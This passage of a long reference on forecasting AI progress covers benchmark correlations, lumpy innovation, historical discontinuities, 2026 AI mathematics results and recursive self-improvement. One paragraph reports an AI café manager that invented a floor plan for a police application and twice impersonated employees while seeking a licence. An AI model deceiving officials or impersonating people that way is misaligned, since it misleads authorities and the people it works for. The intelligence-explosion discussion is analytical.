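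| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual share for human test scores at 40 to 60 percent.

In another comparison, Epoch AI ranked models on pairs of tests and measured how well the rankings agreed. The typical correlation was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics. If machine intelligence consisted of separate tools, the second correlation should be close to zero, because a program that is good at writing software would have no particular reason to be good at geometry.

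### Taking out the trend

Much of this agreement could come from a shared trend. A sample that spans several years includes old models that do badly on every task and new ones that do well on every task, so it will show a strong common factor even if unexpected gains on different tasks are unrelated. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's measurements of task length, which cover models from 2019 to late 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

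To try to separate the two, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores over time and compared only how far each model scored above or below the line. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation captured by one factor fell from 90 to 77 percent, so most of the common factor remained. A model that was unusually good at school arithmetic for its release date was usually also unusually good at writing code (a correlation of 0.90) and, somewhat less reliably, at hard science questions (0.47).

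This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring ρ, but 0.71 isn't an estimate of it. Krakauer had only 19 models with complete scores. Companies also release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the small models predictably fall below the trend on every test. That raises the correlation even though nothing surprising happened.

Forecasts give more direct evidence about surprises. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored for mathematics, programming, long software tasks and AI revenue were too low. If the surprises had been independent and the forecasters unbiased, some of these misses should have been overestimates. Forecasts for employment and total output were more accurate, so the shared error was about AI capabilities and revenue.

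Krakauer also found signs that the common factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most companies were simply training larger models on more text. The share fell to 80 percent for models released in the next six months, and to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He interprets the decline as growing specialisation. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, but it would be expected if developers were now spending more on particular skills.

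### Ability, size or money

Finding a common factor doesn't show what causes it. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that in language models the factor largely reflects model size. Psychologists' methods don't account for size because human test-takers don't differ in this way. Kearns found that once the statistics accounted for model size, the dominant factor disappeared, leaving narrower abilities that described the scores more simply.

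Kearns wanted to measure abilities properly, and a factor that merely tracks model size gets in the way. The factor is also a problem for the slow scenario, because a developer can pay for a larger model and get better scores on most tests at once. Ruan and colleagues found the same link within families of models, where their main factor rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If scale is the cause, gains on different tasks would be correlated even if Hanson is right that there is no general ability called intelligence.

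Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, and companies pay for all of it at the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

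The history of AI includes examples of both. AlphaGo could only play Go, but large language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest pattern in its data, which separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. As of 2025, those models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that investment had not fully carried over to mathematics. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI thought that developers' spending on specialised training data was a better clue, though that spending would also make sense if the benefits spread widely.

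If we live in the contingent world, which is close to Hanson's picture of how skills work, he was right that an advance on one kind of task does little for another. But his timetable doesn't follow, because he pictured separate fields with their own engineers, customers and budgets. A company that trains one model on law, medicine and accounting in the same year makes the three fields advance together, even if they share nothing but the company's funding. Z in the formula above stands for any shared cause, whether that is funding or a theory of intelligence.

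Because different tasks share funding, progress would also slow on most of them at once if investors lost patience or the supply of chips stopped growing, and forecasts for all of them would turn out too early. High correlation makes a much later date more likely as well as a much earlier one. The effect would be severe in the contingent world, where each gain on each test has to be funded separately.

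### Different occupations

Test scores are only a rough guide to how well language models do real work. The broadest measurement of work itself comes from the MIT FutureTech research group. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took the US government's list of job tasks and kept those where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They wrote realistic examples of 6,648 tasks and gave them to 41 models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes.

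The models reached that standard 60 percent of the time. They did as well as an average worker in about half the cases and better in 27 percent. The rate of acceptable answers ranged from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. The researchers left out purely physical work, so the repair tasks are the written parts of those jobs.

When Mertens and colleagues compared newer models with older ones, they found similar gains in nearly all of the 22 groups of occupations. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, suggests from the difference of 19 percentage points between occupations that AI is advancing at different rates in them. But that difference is in how well models perform at one time, and it doesn't show how fast they are improving. The best models were improving by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so legal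 work trailed repair work by roughly two years of progress, compared with the 160 years between bookkeeping and diagnosis in the invented example at the start of this reference.

The comparison overstates AI's abilities in one respect, because AI that gives an acceptable answer 69 percent of the time can't necessarily take over the task. The last few failures may also take much longer to remove in some occupations than in others. Even so, if legal work and repair work needed separate discoveries, it would be surprising for their scores to rise at nearly the same pace over the same few years.

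Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The chance of an acceptable answer was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. By contrast, the slopes that Mertens and colleagues compare imply that on METR's software tasks, a model with a 60 percent chance of success on one task would have about a 34 percent chance on a task ten times as long. Under that pattern, a new model makes big gains on tasks just beyond the old model's reach and small gains elsewhere.

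The MIT researchers call METR's pattern a crashing wave and their own a rising tide. They checked several explanations for the difference, including errors in people's estimates of how long tasks take, but those errors would have to be implausibly large to account for it. They think the most likely reason is that the two patterns come from different kinds of work. One wrong step may stop a program from running, but a manager may still accept a report with one weak paragraph.

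A separate test of paid work supports the same conclusion. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, uses tasks written by experienced people in 44 professions, from estate agents to financial advisers. Wiblin reports that the best models at the time beat the human answers in about 40 percent of cases. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to one from Claude Fable 5 less than 5 percent of the time. The first graders were people and the later ones were AI systems, which may favour work like their own, but less than a year earlier AI graders had also preferred the human answers.

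### Running a business

These tasks all come with clear instructions and the necessary information. Wiblin calls them clean and contrasts them with messy work, where a person has to notice what needs doing, choose among a huge number of possible actions, and wait months to learn whether the choice was good. Messy work also has few of the automatic checks that developers use to train models on clean tasks.

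The results Wiblin collected up to July 2026 are much worse for messy work. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Models were finishing with about $10,000, while the test's designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000. Wiblin thought the models failed to step back and work out what the game rewarded. On AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the leading model fully completed a task about 3 percent of the time.

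Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has gone further and put models in charge of real businesses. Its café in Stockholm opened with $18,000 in cash and had $2,000 left after two months. The AI manager hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also invented the floor plan for that application, twice impersonated employees while trying to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. The cash balance of a San Francisco shop under another AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. New cafés and shops under human managers often lose money too, so the losses are weaker evidence of the AI managers' shortcomings than mistakes like the egg order.

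Models that are better at clean tasks generally seem to be better at messy ones too, though their performance on messy tasks started much lower. The vending-machine results improved about tenfold in a year, while the same models also improved at clean tasks. Claude Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase and also did extremely well on GDPval. An exception is that some newer models earned less from the vending machine because their developers had trained them not to use ruthless business tactics. The overall pattern fits the idea that the same advances help with both kinds of task and that messy tasks are harder.

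It also fits a world in which messy tasks are improving more slowly and will need their own methods. Wiblin says no test can yet show whether the gap is closing, because there is no common unit for measuring progress on both kinds of task. A claim that a model became 20 percent better at mathematics and 10 percent better at running a café has no obvious meaning. He counts this among the most important open questions for forecasting when AI will have very large effects.

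Forecasters could make some progress without a common unit by publishing predictions for clean and messy tests at the same time, then checking whether their errors run in the same direction. If models beat the forecasts for both mathematics and the café in the same year, some cause is probably helping both. If they keep beating the mathematics forecasts while the café forecasts turn out about right, Hanson's assumption may hold between the two kinds of work even though it fails within each.

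### Do the tests select tasks that move together?

Most of the evidence for a common factor comes from tasks that have been made into tests. A good test needs a written question, an answer that someone can mark, and a result within minutes or hours. These features also make a task easy to train on. Scores on such tests would therefore be strongly correlated even if gains on the rest of human work came quite separately.

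Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argued that the well-known charts of AI overtaking people at one skill after another might show one success repeated. Handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and the bar exam all require neither background knowledge of a particular workplace nor a long process of revision. Similarly, nobody expects a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments to soon win the Tour de France. Part of the argument is now out of date, because Wiblin reports that models often complete software tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, with plenty of revision along the way. This weakens the essay's specific claim, but the worry about counting the same success many times remains.

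Another selection effect arises because researchers can measure correlations only among tasks that current models partly manage. When nearly every model gets full marks, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and Krakauer notes that it then becomes useless for this kind of analysis. The same is true of a test on which every model scores zero, so the tasks furthest from automation are left out. The MIT study has a milder version of this problem. Its researchers chose tasks from a government list rather than testing whatever AI developers find interesting, but they kept only those where a language model looked useful.

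People who design tests can also have the opposite effect. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get the most attention, which would make the published collection more varied than a random one. It proposed finding an unusual test that no developer had trained on and checking whether the general factor still predicted the results. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

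Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with three tests from clinical psychology. In one, the subject has to find tokens hidden in boxes without opening the same box twice. In another, the subject sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The third is a set of visual puzzles with a missing piece. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven ordinary AI tests, so the general factor predicted performance on these unfamiliar tasks quite well. But scores on the picture version of the puzzles had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). They correlated instead with scores on another test of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both.

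The models also failed under different conditions than people did. People found nearly all the tokens when they could see a full record of earlier moves, whereas several models scored close to zero when the harder version was presented as pictures. GPT-5 did much better when the researchers also described the same boxes in words. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a strong common factor among text-based tests can exist alongside a skill that varies largely independently.

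The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between the three-factor and one-factor studies to differences in which tests and models the researchers included. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a set of tests broad enough to cover human abilities, and nobody has yet assembled an equivalent set for AI.

The thousand-task example can show how much the choice might matter. Split the tasks into 500 clean ones and 500 messy ones. Within each group the correlation is 0.9, but each group has its own shared luck, so a surprise in one doesn't help predict the other. Machines take over the middle 80 percent of each group in about 49 years, as before, but the midpoints of the two groups are on average 64 years apart. A researcher who tested only clean tasks would measure a correlation of 0.9 and expect one short transition, but that would be correct only for the clean tasks. The second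 group's transition could come generations after the first or overlap with it.

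## How much of progress comes in a few large jumps?

Machines could take over clean and messy work together or generations apart, and either way each transition could come with decades of notice or almost none. The amount of notice depends a lot on lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large innovations. Hanson's claim that no unifying breakthrough will arrive rests heavily on his view that innovation is rarely lumpy.

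### From one discovery to thousands of steps

Hanson gives the example of a single discovery that is two centuries away on average. If a century passes without it, the chance of making it the next year is still 1 in 200.

Suppose human-level AI takes N discoveries, one after another, and the wait for each averages 200/N years, with the same chance of success every year. The total wait averages 200 years whatever N is, but its standard deviation is 200/√N, so the more discoveries are needed, the more predictable the date becomes.

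| Discoveries needed | Standard deviation of the date | Chance of finishing next year | Chance of finishing within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 1 in 200 | 22% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1 in 20,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 63 years | Practically zero | 0.03% |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 6 years | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" corresponds to about 100 discoveries. But even needing two discoveries instead of one makes a surprise next year a hundred times less likely. If each discovery independently has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, the chance of both happening next year is 1 in 10,000. The first discovery also serves as a warning, because it raises the yearly chance of machine intelligence to 1 in 100.

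The table assumes that people know they are at the beginning. Suppose instead that human-level AI takes 100 steps of about two years each, and that nobody knows how many are complete, so every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Researchers complete half a step a year on average, and the step they are working on has a 1 in 100 chance of being the last. The chance of finishing next year is therefore 1 in 200, the same as for a single discovery.

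Hanson acknowledged to AI Impacts that the arrival date will still seem more or less random to people who have no idea how close they are. He answered that experienced researchers do have a rough idea, and that they uniformly say AI is not close. If the field has taken seventy years to get halfway, he argued, it is very unlikely to cover the rest in five. Small steps are therefore reassuring only if experts can judge the distance well, and his survey of them is weak evidence that they can.

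### Citations, locomotives and Go

Hanson's most concrete measure of lumpiness is how citations are distributed among papers. If a few discoveries accounted for most of a field's progress, a few papers should receive most of its citations. He said that the distribution looks the same in every field and period, and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total.

The pattern goes back to Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*. They compared fields from nuclear physics to tropical medicine, mostly using articles published in 1999. The average article had about 39 citations in developmental biology and about 6 in aerospace engineering. But when they divided each article's count by the average for its field and year, the distributions for all the fields were nearly identical. The shared distribution is roughly lognormal, meaning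 that the logarithms of these adjusted counts form a bell curve, with a variance of 1.3.

On that curve, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 12 percent of all citations, and the top 10 percent receive about 44 percent. Hanson is right that the most-cited papers hold a small share of citations. But the bottom half of papers receive only 13 percent, so "lots of little things" slightly understates the role of larger papers in research.

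Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested the claim on 184 fields. If every field followed the same curve, about 10 percent of each field's papers would rank in the overall top tenth after rescaling. The share was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in materials research on paper and wood. Much of the difference came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. Waltman and colleagues concluded that citation distributions are not universal, though many are similar. This correction does little to weaken Hanson's argument, because a twofold difference between the most extreme fields is small compared with what a local intelligence explosion would require.

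A bigger worry, which Hanson acknowledged in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, is that a paper's citations might reflect its rank within its field rather than the size of the advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations however large its advance, and progress would look equally smooth in every field. Hanson thought this unlikely but wanted patent data as a check.

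His other historical example was the locomotive. He said that in a record of the best locomotives over time, starting around 1800, the largest jumps in speed or efficiency made up a small part of the total improvement. He was speaking from memory and named no dataset, so the example adds little evidence.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, because it departed from a pattern in which every team progresses equally at all times, but he thought it no larger than other lumps in seventy years of computing. He also mentioned a blogger's finding that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend in Go over time but on the trend once computing power was taken into account. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself without any human games and became stronger still. Yudkowsky cited it as strong evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change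 anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, although two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. This comparison works best with a long record like that of earthquakes, and AI had only a few decades of results to judge by.

### Large pipes and large services

A dramatic advance can also matter less than it appears to. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared two improvements in pipes. One makes every pipe cheaper. The other works only on the largest pipes, so it produces spectacular demonstrations, but the total gain is limited because most of the value of pipes is in the small ones. He thought deep learning was like the second improvement, because it needed large datasets and skilled staff, while most firms that wanted advanced AI really needed simple statistics on tidier data.

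He also said that self-driving vehicles might displace most drivers within a few decades without breaking the historical pace of automation. He would be proved wrong if automation clearly exceeded that pace, which would require another ten jobs that each employ as many people as driving to be automated in the same period.

The pipe comparison was reasonable for the systems of the time, which each firm had to train on its own data. With general-purpose models, the developer pays for the training once, and a small firm that wants help with a letter needs neither a dataset nor a specialist. In that respect, these models are much closer to an improvement in all pipes, although ten more jobs the size of driving have not disappeared.

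In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 Overcoming Bias post responding to Drexler's report, Hanson distinguished two kinds of lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy when a few discoveries matter most. Tasks are lumpy when one system can do many of them much more efficiently than separate specialists can. He compared the second kind with the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to dominate each industry, and these monopolists to merge into a few giant companies that ran the whole economy. Most scholars now doubt that firms would grow so large, because a firm does better to buy from outsiders unless the work needs close coordination. Hanson expected AI services to stay fairly separate for the same reason.

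Hanson quoted critics who disagreed, including Rohin Shah, who argued that in deep learning a system trained on a whole problem at once tends to beat one that engineers have divided into parts. Hanson answered that even the best systems had a lot of internal structure, and that more capable ones would need much more.

The critics were closer to what happened on tasks, since one model now does work that he expected to be split among many services. That doesn't settle the question about innovation. A company can combine a thousand small improvements in one new model, and its customers then see a jump on many tasks at once. They get less warning, even when the engineers saw steady progress.

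### A search for jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* collected historical trends in which progress might have jumped, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of travel across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Of 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. There were 88 jumps in all, from 63 events.

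Many apparent jumps in progress looked large only because the earlier data were sparse or noisy. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten events that clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure about 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | More than a week by ship | 98 words in 16 hours |
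| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The fastest ocean liners | About four times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives up to about twice as effective as TNT, weight for weight | About 4,500 times as effective |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | About 14 hours from Moscow to New York | About 24 minutes |

Large, clear jumps of this kind appeared in 32 percent of the trends and supplied on average 14 percent of a trend's total progress. They occurred about once per thousand years of each trend, which implies an 18 percent chance of at least one in two centuries. These figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers chose trends that people had suggested as likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a different list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to show big jumps. Its author guessed that closer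 study would confirm four of them, and thought even that might be too many.

The evidence here fits Hanson's view well, since most progress came without such jumps and most trends never had one. But a one-in-twelve to one-in-three chance of such a jump is too high to ignore for something as important as human-level AI.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the pace of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians more than doubled the height record again within about a century. But progress doesn't always continue, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

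### Small steps that cross a threshold

Some of the jumps came from steady improvement. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a short distance. Aeroplanes gained speed and range together over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane could cover the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The record then jumped because it reflected years of improvements in speed all at once.

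Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts most of the way across the ocean has to travel very fast, so the first one to get across was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone following the trend in rockets could have predicted the jump, but a forecaster who looked only at the fastest crossing so far would have missed it.

Nuclear weapons involved both a threshold and a new discovery. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a commenter on Hanson's 2018 post pointed out that many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield before it jumped from zero to 22 kilotons. Physicists had also recently discovered the source of energy, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to exploit it. The weapons required both the small improvements and the new physics.

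### Image recognition and the transformer

The best-known jump in modern AI came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs assigned photographs to one of a thousand categories. The winning program's error rate fell from about 28 percent in 2010 to about 26 percent in 2011, then to about 15 percent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. At the earlier pace, that last drop would have taken roughly five years.

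Five years is a small jump by the standards of the AI Impacts study. Grace judged that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, and that the trend was very short. She found the history of computer chess so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of its time stood out.

AlexNet also combined several advances. Its basic design and learning method dated from the 1980s. By 2012 researchers had graphics chips cheap enough to train a large network and more than a million labelled photographs to train it on. The winning error rate fell below 4 percent by 2015, so the faster pace after 2012 was probably more important than the jump that year. This fits Grace's observation about jumps.

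Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 for translation. On the standard test from English to German it scored 28.4 points, about two more than the previous best. This was a small step in translation quality, but the design could process all the words of a passage in parallel, which made it much easier to train on large amounts of text with many chips. Three years later, GPT-3 had about 800 times as many adjustable numbers as the largest 2017 version.

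The transformer shows a difficulty with the experiment Hanson proposed, in which researchers would vary architecture and effort separately. At 2017 levels of effort, the transformer was a modest improvement, but its value grew as developers spent more on it. An experiment at one scale could have found a small effect of architecture and missed that the effect grew with spending. The result was still a sequence of larger and larger models over several years, rather than one leap.

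### The mathematics results of 2026

The most recent candidate for a jump is in mathematics. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by December 2026 AI alone or people with heavy AI help had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder saw no precedent for this in the history of science. On AI Impacts' scale, it would be at least a moderate jump if mathematicians would have needed ten years or more to solve the same problems at their earlier pace.

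Smaller results came first. By February 2026, AI tools had helped solve about 100 of the 1,179 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). The early successes came from finding existing solutions to similar problems, but in at least two cases ChatGPT constructed an original proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős proposed in 1946. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and on October 6 it released hundreds more solutions by the same model, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers,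 followed on November 20.

The number of open problems an AI has solved can jump even while its ability rises steadily. Mathematicians have already solved the problems that are easy for them, so those that remain cluster just beyond human reach. Suppose an AI's ability starts at zero and rises by one point a year, and every open problem has a difficulty between 100 and 110 points. The AI solves none of them for a century, then all of them in ten years.

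The October release fits this explanation fairly well. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major problems and that it solved 372, some of them only in part or in special cases. A model that had moved far past the whole range of difficulty should have solved many more. The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21 percent of the solutions were counterexamples, so the results don't look like the product of one trick that suits one kind of question. The ability also wasn't confined to one company, since the Riemann proof came from a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude.

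A single innovation could still have produced the ability that crossed the threshold. OpenAI has published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the solutions, and no data on the problems the model failed to solve. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the last step was a new training method or the latest of many refinements.

Forecasters had little warning in either case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said he and his colleagues prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.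 They could see AI improving, but nobody knew how much ability the proof would take. This is the weak point in Hanson's argument about warning, because a long series of small steps warns only people who know where the threshold is.

Mathematics also shows the limits of his citation measure. Hanson said in 2019 that mathematics was no lumpier than other fields by that measure, and Radicchi and colleagues found the usual variance of 1.3 there. But past citations reflected how human mathematicians made progress, so they could not show what would happen once machines began doing mathematics.

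### Crowded fields

Christiano expects smooth progress for a different reason. When many capable people compete to improve the same thing, they have usually found the easy gains already, so a large leap would mean all of them had overlooked something valuable. If so, jumps should be more common where few people are trying.

Some of Grace's results support him. Trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. People often have little reason to push such a feature as far as it will go. One of the ten clear cases was the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that was about five times as heavy as any before it and lost money for years. Grace's best explanation for the jump is that the ship's designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

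Christiano's rule is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a field. Shipping companies had competed for decades to cross the Atlantic fastest, so in 1918 Atlantic travel was a crowded field that had improved smoothly. Long-distance aviation was young and small. A forecaster who applied the rule to ocean liners would have expected another slight improvement in 1919. After that year's transatlantic flight, one could say that the relevant field had been aviation, but that would not have helped the forecaster beforehand.

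The same ambiguity affects mathematics. If the relevant field is mathematics itself, it was as crowded as any in science, because thousands of people had worked on its famous problems for generations. If it is AI, the jump came from a few companies that had only recently built models able to attempt research problems. Christiano's rule is more useful when forecasters apply it to the neighbouring trend that is catching up, in this case the ability of general-purpose models. Competition between AI companies may keep that ability rising smoothly, while each occupation or science still changes abruptly when the models become good enough for it.

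### What would change Hanson's mind

Hanson named several kinds of evidence that would make him more likely to expect large jumps. The most direct would be a new architecture that made a system 10 or 100 times better, since one team could then leap ahead of the rest. He thought a 10 percent gain would be valuable but would make little difference to when human-level AI arrives. The transformer's initial advantage over its rivals was closer to 10 percent than to tenfold, and developers have since shared the design widely.

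Hanson also said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came within about three months of each other, and either would have been extraordinary a year earlier. They may not count as two independent lumps, because the same rise in ability probably produced both. Hanson's earthquake comparison treats each event as a separate draw, but an aftershock is weaker evidence of how often earthquakes happen than of the earthquake that caused it.

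In his 2018 post, he proposed testing whether progress in machine learning had become unusually lumpy by checking whether a few of the field's recent papers were receiving an unusually large share of citations. He expected to find nothing out of the ordinary.

The paper that introduced the transformer is a serious problem for Hanson's view, because it is the kind of outlier he said he didn't expect. Google Scholar, which counts citations generously, lists well over 100,000 for it. Even if the average machine learning paper of 2017 had 100 citations, the transformer paper would have more than 1,000 times the average. On the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, the chance of any given paper doing so well is less than one in ten billion. The curve describes ordinary papers better than the extreme top, though, and the field's enormous growth since 2017 inflates the count. One paper also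 can't settle a question about the whole distribution.

Hanson's last proposed indicator concerns jobs. He had studied ratings, collected over twenty years, of how automated about 800 American occupations were. About 25 ordinary job characteristics explained half of the differences in these ratings, and this pattern had barely changed. He suggested tracking the ratings to see whether machines began to take over different kinds of work, or whether automation began to affect wages and employment, where he had found almost no effect. His results date from 2019, before general-purpose models were widely used. An update could show whether the jumps in image recognition, language and mathematics have reached ordinary jobs.

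## Could AI that speeds up AI research end gradual progress?

Nearly all of Hanson's evidence for small, steady steps, including the locomotives, citation counts and job ratings, comes from times when people did the research. The people who made each improvement thought no faster than those who made the last. AI that does research would change that, and building it would not require a theory of intelligence.

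In the invented world described earlier, machines master bookkeeping after 40 years, translation after 80, driving after 120 and diagnosis after 200. Suppose that in year 40 a program appears that helps engineers write and test other programs and doubles the pace of work in every field. The translation team still learns nothing that would help the medical team, but machines now master translation in year 60, driving in year 80 and diagnosis in year 120. If the program makes the work ten times as fast, the dates become years 44, 48 and 56.

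This is the hardest case for the slow scenario because one tool would contradict two of its claims. Progress would be faster than historical rates, and the dates for different fields would move together because the same tool sped them up. A field that has to wait for patients to respond to treatment would gain less than the example assumes. But the tool could also help engineers write its successor, so the gain could exceed tenfold.

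### When a loop speeds up and when it fades

In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

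Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each better design is also harder to find. A simple growth equation of the kind economists use for research includes it. Let A be the capability of AI systems and E the research effort that people and machines together put into improving them:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ / A^β

E = A^φ

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. It is usually below 1, because ten researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast as one. β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones, and φ (phi) measures how much a better AI adds to research effort. Putting the second line into the first gives

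growth rate of A = c · A^(φλ − β)

If φλ is larger than β, growth speeds up as capability rises. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. If φλ is smaller, each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before.

A rough value for λ is 0.55, the exponent on labour in an equation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In the equation, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where computing power is what researchers use to test their ideas. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The table below assumes that each doubling of capability doubles the labour (φ = 1) and that the first doubling takes a year.

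| Each doubling makes the next one | Time for the second doubling | Time for the tenth | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as hard | 10.7 months | 4 months | 6 years |
| 1.46 times as hard | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.8 times as hard | 14.8 months | 6.4 years | 30 years |

In the first row, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into nine years. That can't happen, so some physical limit would have to make the equation fail first, but capability could be very high by then. In the last row, progress becomes very slow even though AI does twice as much research after every doubling.

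Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, uses richer models with several such loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1 percent. Acceleration depends on the strength of the loop, which is the product of its elasticities, and the loop sustains itself only if its strength is at least 1. In the simple equation, the strength is φλ/β, which is about 1.45 in the first row of the table and 0.65 in the last.

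AI companies also hire people and buy chips, so progress continues even when the loop is weak. If those outside inputs grow steadily, a loop of strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace they would produce alone by 1/(1 − s). A strength of 0.2 makes progress a quarter faster, and a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. AI could therefore permanently speed up its own improvement without an explosion.

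### Tools that improve tools: the 2008 exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this loop in 2008. Hanson pointed out that toolmakers also use tools, so a better lathe helps make a better drill, which in turn helps make a better lathe. He granted that a set of tools sometimes improves very quickly this way, but said such bursts usually end soon. He said no more than three in human history had been strong and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate.

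He then imagined a venture capitalist reading a business plan from UberTool, a firm that has found some tools that are very good at improving one another. The firm plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Yudkowsky answered that by "recursion" he meant an AI working to redesign the algorithms it thinks with, which is stronger than tools helping to make tools. Chip designers had used better computers to design better computers for decades, but their brains had stayed the same.

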